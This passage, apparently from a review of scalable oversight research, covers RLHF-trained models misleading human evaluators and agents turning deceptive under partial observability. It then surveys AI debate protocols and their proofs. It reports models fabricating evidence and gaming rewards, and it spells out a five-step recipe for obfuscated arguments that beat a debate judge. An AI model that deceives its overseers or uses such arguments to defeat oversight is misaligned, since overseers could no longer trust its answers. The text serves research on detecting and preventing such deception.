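The evaluators were no lazier after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the programs. When arguing for wrong answers, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often.

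Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they fixed these problems for the general reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

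They didn't repeat the human study. The newer model also accounts for part of the difference, because when they restored the cuts, the reward gaming didn't return, though accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. That may be so, but their paper hadn't mentioned the cuts, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The results still fit the theory of partial observability, since the reward model was itself an evaluator that couldn't see what it was judging.

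Later experiments support the basic mechanism in agents that take many steps. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) covers role-playing, online shopping and web search, with raters who don't see everything the agent does. The agents were sometimes deceptive before any reinforcement learning, and training for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100 per cent.

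Rewarding influence directly has a similar effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), training models only on how far they shifted a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned tactics, including fabrication. An honest argument and a dishonest one earned the same reward if they shifted beliefs equally.

### More information, better models of belief, and help from AI

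The most direct remedy is to show evaluators more. Because full inspection takes a lot of work, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on full information with many that take less work. This assumes that full information exists in a form people can use. Lang and Forré point out that someone may see every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Evaluators also have to stay attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation is fluent, and that training on such approvals could reinforce the conditions that weakened the overseer's judgement.

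*RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which people see a simulated outcome of an AI's advice before giving feedback on it. If the simulation is accurate, they can judge the advice by its consequences instead of by what the AI promises.

Explicit belief models require knowing what evaluators believe, which differs from person to person. Lang and Forré relax this requirement. In their approach, a model only needs to be flexible enough to represent every return and every set of ratings that the evaluator's real beliefs allow, as long as no ambiguity remains. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model. This assumes that a simple linear map can translate the AI's features into the evaluator's, and they haven't tested it. A more flexible model also leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

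Evaluators could also ask the AI what it did. In the terminal example, a truthful answer to "did the installation fail?" would remove the incentive to hide errors. But if people reward the answers they find believable, the AI may learn to report what a human observer would believe, which brings back the original problem. Lang and colleagues note that the evaluator would no longer need a model of their own beliefs, but researchers would need a way to read the AI's beliefs. A second AI with an incentive to expose what the first one left out might help without anyone having to read the first AI's beliefs, and debate relies on this idea.

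## What did debate promise, and how did experiments with people reveal arguments nobody could refute?

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a method for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. If one leaves out an awkward fact or hides an error, the other can win by pointing it out. The judge can therefore know much less than either debater, so the method might keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them.

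Both systems state an answer, then take turns making short statements. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This continues until one of them gives up on changing the judge's mind.

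The complete case for Bali would cover beaches, prices, weather and every possible reply to every point. The debate follows only one line of argument, but a strong opponent will steer it towards the weakest part of the case. If the answer holds up there, the rest is probably sound too. Similarly, an amateur Go player can't evaluate a professional's moves, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and conclude that the winner probably played better.

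This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tried it on a toy problem. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time.

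### Reaching a whole proof through one step

The argument that debate scales is a theorem in which an arbitrary polynomial-time procedure replaces the human judge. It concludes that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE. A single AI system offering a proof lets the judge settle only questions in NP. If a second system may attack the proof, the judge can settle harder questions, which ask whether the first system has a statement that survives every reply the second could make. Each further turn adds another layer of replies, and a polynomial number of turns reaches PSPACE.

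Counting prime numbers shows how a long calculation fits into a short debate. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims 169. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 169. If she says 95 up to 500 and 74 above it, Bob attacks the 74, because the true figure is 73. Alice must then split the upper half, perhaps into 37 primes up to 750 and 37 above, and Bob attacks the second 37, which should be 36. After about ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that one number.

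A debate over all the numbers up to 2^1000 would need only about 1,000 rounds. But Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps, far more than any computer could run. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they listed this assumption as a gap for later theory to fill.

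The theorem assumes unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real systems to have. The hope was that a trained model would represent problems in ways that let it reach answers whose full justification, in terms people can follow, would be far too long to write down. In a debate, it would explain only the disputed parts. This works only if a debater who knows that an argument is wrong can also find where it goes wrong. Unlimited computing power guarantees this ability, so the theorem doesn't need to list it as a separate condition. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice names the lemma on page 1729 that contains the first mistake. They worry about whether the judge could follow the argument that followed, but assume that Alice could find the lemma.

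### Physicists in place of machines

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people. Debaters who understood physics stood in for highly capable AI systems, and judges who knew little physics stood in for human overseers. In *Writeup*, published in early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that if laypeople can't get honest answers out of human experts, they will probably struggle to get them from AI systems with superhuman expertise.

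Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set this bar because they wanted to find a systematic advantage for honesty, which a small statistical improvement would not show.

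The first debates were free text, and they didn't work reliably even with very smart judges who spent about an hour on each. Crowd workers also tended to rush. Eventually the team accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges were attentive but still needed help. By August 2020, Barnes was recruiting outsiders who were good at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*.

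### Problems that better rules could fix

Dishonest debaters won many of the early debates by evading questions. One debater, asked about an iceberg whose density varied, pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. In response, the team structured the debates into rounds. In each round, each debater made a few short claims, the other objected to some of them, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The last round was about a very narrow claim, and it decided the debate.

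Once debates had this structure, a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but together gave a misleading impression, so attacking any single claim would fail. The team therefore included in every round the question of which answer was better given everything both sides had said, so that the honest debater could dispute the overall impression. They also stopped asking whether statements were true, which can be hopelessly unclear, and instead asked which of two answers was better.

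Ambiguous language was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more, but the ice and the air together don't. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and the air together if the opponent questioned the overflow. Explaining this took longer than the time the judge had.

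The solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the contradiction to the judge. Since nobody can copy a person, the human debaters used substitutes, such as returning to an earlier round when an answer was surprising.

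Cross-examination also extended the theorem to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and covers questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. In the original protocol, each intermediate stage of a calculation must be short enough to describe to the judge. With cross-examination, a debater can commit to an enormous object without writing it down, because the opponent can question saved copies of the debater about any part of it and expose any inconsistency. The proof still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

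Debates could also go in circles. When the choice of the next disputed claim alternated at random between the two sides, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate would never reach anything the judge could settle. Under the new rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. An honest debater who knows where the error is can recover those points by reaching it, while a dishonest one attacking a sound argument loses points with every choice and finds no error.

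The scoring had to change too, because some answers are probabilities. If the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99, a judge who simply picks whoever turned out closer will choose the dishonest debater 98 times in a hundred. The team switched to a logarithmic score, under which the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest answer scores better on average.

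Most of these rules help an honest debater show the judge an error the debater has already located. They do little for a debater who knows the conclusion is wrong but not where the mistake is.

### Errors that neither side can find

The team had met such a case by the end of 2019. Beth Barnes, who led the experiments with Christiano, played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (pressure falls where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say why.

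In *Debate update*, published in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and reported that they had no solution. A dishonest argument is obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and the following conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to invalidate the argument.
- The argument is so large that searching it step by step, or at random, is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
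- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
- The honest debater can't convince the judge that a flaw in an honest argument would have been easy to find.

Formal logic gives a simple way to build such an argument. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Together they prove F. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim is wrong. Each of the two can then be split in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and exactly one is false.

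An opponent who knew where the false claim was could reach it in ten rounds by halving the argument each time, but one who guessed at each split would have one chance in 1,024. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, ten random checks find it 1 per cent of the time, and 500 checks find it half the time. Random checks work better when an argument can survive a few errors. If it failed only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, ten checks would find a bad step in a failed argument about 65 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument that is small enough to search, or one whose conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

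In ordinary language, the recipe for an obfuscated argument is looser:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Check that the sub-claim would really help your case if people accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
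4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for the new claims, many times over.

Eventually either the claim being defended happens to be true, or the debater has collected many substantial false claims that the other side has failed to refute, and almost anything follows easily from enough such claims. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They drew the arguments as trees of sub-questions, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

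### Why the judge cannot tell

Honest arguments can be long and depend on every step, just as obfuscated ones do, so these features don't reliably tell a judge which kind an argument is. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics questions, one tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was over whether something was almost certain or 96 per cent likely. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater there, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

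An obfuscated argument also differs from its author's actual reasoning, but this doesn't reliably distinguish it from an honest argument. An honest expert may have reached the answer through intuition or a shortcut that the judge wouldn't accept, and then has to build a longer argument for the debate.

Whether or not a complicated argument is honest, the judge sees one debater who considers it sound and another who insists it contains an error but can't find it. The steps the judge checks are all correct if the argument is honest and nearly all correct if it isn't. Making a debater lose for failing to find the flaw rewards obfuscation, but making any long argument lose once somebody doubts it would make most honest arguments useless. Buhl and colleagues point out that even a draw is good enough for a dishonest debater, because training that mostly produces draws gives honesty no advantage.

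### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but fast tests can show that a number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them.

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has such factors. The honest debater says yes, reports the result of one of these tests, and gives a mathematical proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no. They choose a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. (A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The original example lets the second claim run on past the square root, but the larger of the two primes is always up there, which would give away the first step.)

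The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but not which. If they always knew, they could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,024 steps, which would solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake they can't locate. However far the two sides break down their arguments, they end at some small claim that one calls true and the other calls very probably true.

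Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of a well-known test is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The judge could then treat the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake as good evidence that there isn't one, and give little weight to the honest debater's failure to find the factor. Judges might also learn to distrust any argument that depends on factoring. But Barnes and Christiano worried that physics arguments offer no such obvious difference in difficulty. People have believed incorrect mathematical proofs for years before anyone found the error.

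### What debaters with limited computing power can support

Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. Debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur), which is probably much smaller than PSPACE. Debate also adds less in this case, because debaters who can go through the whole argument can write it all down, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step.

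This matters for AI because a model may have learned things that it can't justify step by step. Human experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. Barnes gave an example in a 2021 interview on Filan's AI safety podcast. A model might rely on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. In a debate, it could give figures for how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to dispute one of them. But neither debater would remember how the rule did on each example, so neither could say which figure was wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought that such knowledge would need a method that lets people trust what a model has learned from data without checking each case by debate.

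The problem also affects amplification, in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the whole process, and the cycle repeats with harder questions. Irving and colleagues regarded amplification as closely related to debate, because the complexity class PSPACE can be defined by either long contests between two players or deep recursion. In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the model can't answer. Even if everyone involved is honest, the resulting wrong answer can look just like a right one reached through a good breakdown, and telling them apart may require unpacking the entire tree of questions.

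### What the experiments added

Years earlier, Irving and others had raised the theoretical worry that the best play might be too hard for real debaters to compute. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), some misleading arguments seem plausible but take so long to rebut that a dishonest debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience. Barnes and colleagues described much of the problem in their first write-up, calling it the long computation problem. The one new observation from the experiments, according to Barnes and Christiano, was that dishonest debaters using ordinary language can often create these situations in a way that is hard to tell from honest play. So a difficulty with certain hard questions might also give debaters a general strategy for lying.

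The evidence that this strategy works is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments and judged from these that a practised debater could produce them in general. She added that an argument about mechanics might strike her as fishy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. One of the researchers said that other experts had not systematically tried to find the flaws. The dishonest debaters were also people, who may be worse at this than a model trained to win.

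Later researchers have still mostly treated the problem as real. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an honest opponent who can only guess which sub-claim is false, and says that avoiding this is an area of active research. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human experiments and that debates may drift towards it in some settings, which is a stronger reading than Barnes's own account supports. The paper also calls the 2018 assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and proposes a protocol meant to let an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one.

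## Have later debate protocols removed the problem of obfuscated arguments?

An obfuscated argument works because the honest debater has to find a flaw in something too large to search. Later protocols take two approaches to this problem. One requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The other changes the rules so that the honest debater can win without finding the flaw. Both come with proofs, but neither makes debate work for every question.

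### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced the all-powerful debaters of the original theorem with debaters limited to polynomial time. One debater, Alice, does the task and writes down every step. The other, Bob, reads it all and either accepts it or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper's example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. No expert has time to read every contract a model drafts during training, but an expert could judge one disputed clause.

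Obfuscation fails here because a person must be able to judge every step, which rules out the small claims in Barnes and Christiano's recipe that neither debater could tell true from false. Bob can predict how a person would judge each step, so he can find the bad step in a million-step argument with roughly a million predictions. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

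The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little in the original kind of debate too. For a question that a circuit of a million logic gates can answer, the judge has to read at most 23 bits. But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't address obfuscation.

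Doubly-efficient debate gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, which was to reach answers whose full justification would be too long to write down. A model that writes software would have to document how and why each piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. The protocol does not cover anything a model knows only from patterns in its training data. Formally, it covers problems in NP and MA, with human judgements as part of the check. Barnes and Christiano expected about the same of debaters with limited computing power.

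The protocol also needs a condition on how errors add up. People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper treats each human judgement as a random draw with some probability of "yes". Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and says that 75 per cent of raters would call one study flawed. If Bob objects, raters vote on that study, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to 75 per cent. A misstatement too small for the vote to detect can still matter if it recurs at every step. In a chain of 1,000 steps that are each 99.9 per cent reliable, the conclusion holds only 37 per cent of the time.

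The theorem therefore requires the argument to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps, and reading the whole argument would then take less work. Even with K = 1, the protocol as printed calls for millions of sampled judgements of the disputed step. Later protocols needed a similar condition, which turned out to be hard to define correctly.

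### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes back to splitting a claim into smaller ones without writing everything out. Alice is the prover. Bob is the estimator, and his only job is to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward that is larger the more probability he gave to her answer.
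2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. Together they imply a probability for the claim they support.
4. If that differs from the probability Bob gave the claim before, Alice gains the difference when she bet in the right direction and loses it when she didn't.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats on it with higher stakes.
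6. In the last round the judge rules on one small claim, and that ruling settles the final bet.

Suppose Alice knows that her claim is true, but Bob gives it a 30 per cent probability. She bets that this is too low and breaks the claim into three sub-claims that must all hold. If Bob rates each at 90 per cent and treats them as independent, his figures imply 73 per cent for the main claim, and Alice gains 0.43 times the stake. To stay consistent, he has to rate each at about 67 per cent. Alice then picks one of the three and bets "too low" again, and Bob faces the same choice at higher stakes. Eventually he either raises his figures and loses stake for the inconsistency, or the judge confirms a small claim that he called doubtful. The stakes rise fast enough for Alice's gain at that point to outweigh her earlier losses.

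Suppose that Alice's claim is false and she obfuscates by splitting it into ten sub-claims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. In the original protocol Bob had to guess which one to attack, and would usually guess wrong. Here he can say that exactly one is false, so each is 90 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent with his earlier view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she picks a sub-claim at random and bets that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero.

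Bob doesn't need to find the flaw, because his probabilities only have to be as uncertain as the situation warrants. Alice can gain only if she knows something about the flaw's location that those probabilities leave out. Because Bob has comparable abilities, he can account for anything she can work out.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

In the corrected July 2026 version of the paper, the two parts of the guarantee depend on ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its sub-claims, and on d, the number of levels of splitting.

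- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and the argument is stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, not too much larger than she is, who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error η. Here P is the share of questions that she answers correctly.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she lies on a fifth of the questions, a good enough Bob limits her to about 0.8/256. Alice does better by being honest, but the difference is less than a thousandth of the final round's stake, so training has to detect a weak signal.

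The proof of soundness constructs Bob by an imaginary training process. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely, and adjusts his probabilities whenever some test built from Alice's abilities can tell them from the truth. A standard result about such corrections limits the number of adjustments, so the finished Bob isn't much larger than Alice. But nobody could run this process, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has. As with the approximation theorem in Hanada's notes, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not whether ordinary training would find him.

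The proof also fits Bob to one particular Alice. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Bob may still fail on a particular one. His size grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, because he must assign a probability to every combination of answers. With ten sub-claims, the bound on his size contains a factor of at least a million.

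Making Bob's job easier makes Alice's harder. If her argument is unstable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can add up, Bob can defeat a true claim by giving slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims. Completeness therefore requires stability. Soundness doesn't, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making her argument unstable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, because it has no way to distinguish them. An honest Alice needs to find only one stable way of splitting the claim, even if most ways are unstable.

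### A definition that left out correlated errors

The first version of the paper, a 2025 preprint by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, defined stability incorrectly. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, this caused an error in the main theorem, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors after the preprint, found and fixed it.

A sub-claim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, and its conditional probability is its chance of being true given the answers to the sub-claims before it. The original definition mistakenly considered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all within some small ε of the truth, while the corrected one considers every estimator whose marginal probabilities are that close.

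Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and all 99 do. Bob gives each paper a 95 per cent chance of supporting it, so each of his figures is off by 5 points. If his doubts about the papers are independent, the chance that at least 50 fail to support the claim is practically zero, and the conclusion remains almost certain. But if he says there is a 5 per cent chance that all the papers fail together, each paper's figure is still off by 5 points, and the conclusion is now off by 5 points too. If he says there is a nearly 10 per cent chance that a random group of exactly 50 papers fails, each paper's figure is still off by 5 points, but the conclusion is off by nearly 10.

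The original definition of stability ignored a Bob who thinks that the papers fail together, so that if the first fails, the second certainly does too. That conditional probability is as wrong as it could be, so the definition didn't count him as a small deviation from the truth. But the rules let him play this way, and Alice can't punish him much for it, because he is seldom far wrong about any one paper. The definition measured the wrong quantity and made arguments look more stable than they were.

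In the corrected definition, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the marginal probabilities can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The original definition required errors to shrink at each level up the argument, by half in the main theorem. In the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose outcome the sub-claims can change, so errors may grow by up to a factor of ρ at each level. This is why the payoffs in the corrected proof shrink by a factor of ρ per level.

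The error affected only completeness, since soundness did not depend on stability. A lab that trusted the old theorem might have trained honest provers that lost debates they should have won, but the error would not have given dishonest provers a way to win.

### How much searching stability saves

The corrected definition matches fractional block sensitivity, an existing quantity in complexity theory. It is defined for a rule that combines the answers to sub-claims into a conclusion, and for a particular list of answers. A sensitive block is a set of answers that changes the conclusion if all of them flip. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that can be spread over the sub-claims, with no negative weights, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

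*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a majority vote among papers. Suppose Alice claims a majority by saying that 66 of 99 papers support her. If she doesn't have a majority, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, since otherwise at least 50 would remain, which is still a majority. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers therefore gives every sensitive block (a set of papers that would change the outcome if they were wrong) a total of at least 1, and the weights sum to ρ = 66/17, or about 4. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the subject, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a wrong one.

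Now suppose that each paper's claim rests on 99 further pieces of evidence with the same margin, and each of those on 99 more. A full search would cover 99³ = 970,299 items. Bob's random route down the three levels ends at a false item at least once in about 4³ = 64 attempts. The saving depends on Alice's margin:

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | ρ | ρ³, for three levels |
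|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 55 of 99 support it | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 steps must hold, as in a proof | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

(Rounding ρ up to 4 changes the 59 to 64.) At 50 papers out of 99, any single error overturns the conclusion, and Bob has to search about an eighth as much as he would without the protocol. When every step must hold, as in a mathematical proof, the protocol doesn't reduce his search at all.

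### A protocol that tests sensitivity directly

Li and Xun, who had helped to correct the stability definition, published a simpler protocol with Chen and Brown-Cohen in 2026. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and gives an answer to each. Her answers must support her claim under a combining rule that everyone has agreed on in advance. Bob then calculates ρ. If it is above a set limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves on to it. After d levels, the judge checks the claim that remains.

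If Alice's claim is false, correcting her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The sub-claim he picks is then also false, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. Over d levels, Alice loses a debate over a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

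An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can solve its sub-claims wins every time, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses once. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 64 debates catch a false claim at least 63 per cent of the time, and 300 debates catch it about 99 per cent of the time. The argument that RSA-2048 has no factors in any of a long list of ranges would fail at the start, because it depends on every range having no factors, which makes its ρ very high.

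The new protocol handles the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. They hold for each question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Bob can follow one fixed strategy without adapting to a particular Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. However, Alice must still be able to answer every sub-claim she makes.

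### Why a better protocol needs more than a black box

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They combined Bob and the judge into a single checker, let it see Alice's entire tree of claims, and allowed it to ask for m human judgements in any order. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, some set of wrong answers would reverse the conclusion while giving the checker at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing. The errors can be hidden where the checker looks least, because high sensitivity means there is always such a place.

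A checker who is right at least 90 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 0.8ρ^d judgements. With three levels, that is 52 judgements for ρ = 4 and 100,000 when 50 of 99 papers support the claim. The count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say. The limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because Bob must go through every step even though the judge doesn't.

Like all earlier theory of debate, the proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the checker can put questions to it but can't see how it works. Some classical results in complexity theory are stronger because the checker can use the code of the computation. Li and colleagues doubt that this approach would carry over, since it would require something like reading the code of human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about judgement would be enough, or whether Bob could exploit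 the limits of Alice's computing power.

A separate line of work suggests that the limit also applies without debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a single AI prove its answer to the verifier, partly because debate needs two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the human answers can't change the result. The verifier then spot-checks roughly 1/ε answers. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

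Chen and colleagues also show that the verifier needs to consult the source of answers only once if the source behaves like a low-degree polynomial and the AI's computing power is limited. A low-degree polynomial is a formula so regular that its values at a few points constrain all the others. A database can be recast in this form, but there is no evident reason to expect the same of human judgement.

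### Which real questions have stable arguments

Questions that people settle by pooling evidence are the best candidates. Scientists who combine many studies often repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, to see whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. Software can have overlapping tests, so doubts about any single test matter little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the estimator to a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests there.

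The contract with the misplaced comma is a bad candidate, since one wrong clause can ruin it. The same goes for any claim that something has no flaws, such as a claim that a program has no security holes. Overseers of powerful AI systems will often want to know whether such claims are true.

One defence of the restriction to stable arguments is that nobody should trust an argument that fails if any one of many fuzzy human judgements is wrong. This is persuasive for social science but much less so for mathematics, where a proof can have thousands of essential steps and still be reliable because each step is close to certain. Such a proof is unstable because of its structure, so its instability is weak evidence about whether it is sound.

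Unstable arguments can sometimes be made stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence can replace each human judgement in an argument, if there are enough pieces. But if the pieces share a source, people may misjudge them all in the same way, and the majority will be wrong. Establishing independence requires knowing where the evidence came from, which asking people more questions can't reveal. Stability was needed only so that honest provers could win, but a mistake about independence could let a false answer through.

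The evidence that stable arguments are common is mostly that such examples seem plausible. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have shown some gains in the judges' accuracy on standard datasets, but accuracy doesn't measure how much a conclusion depends on each part of the argument for it.

The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out in 2020 were unstable, meaning that small differences at the ends of the branches were enough to reverse the conclusion. The two sides disagreed there by about four percentage points at most, yet disagreed completely about the answer. But these arguments covered only two questions, and neither Barnes nor Christiano was trying to write a stable argument.

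## What does debate assume about its judge and about training?

Debate protocols reduce a large dispute to a small one. The proofs behind them assume that the judge decides the small question correctly and that training brings the debaters to the game's equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy.

### How much depends on one small ruling

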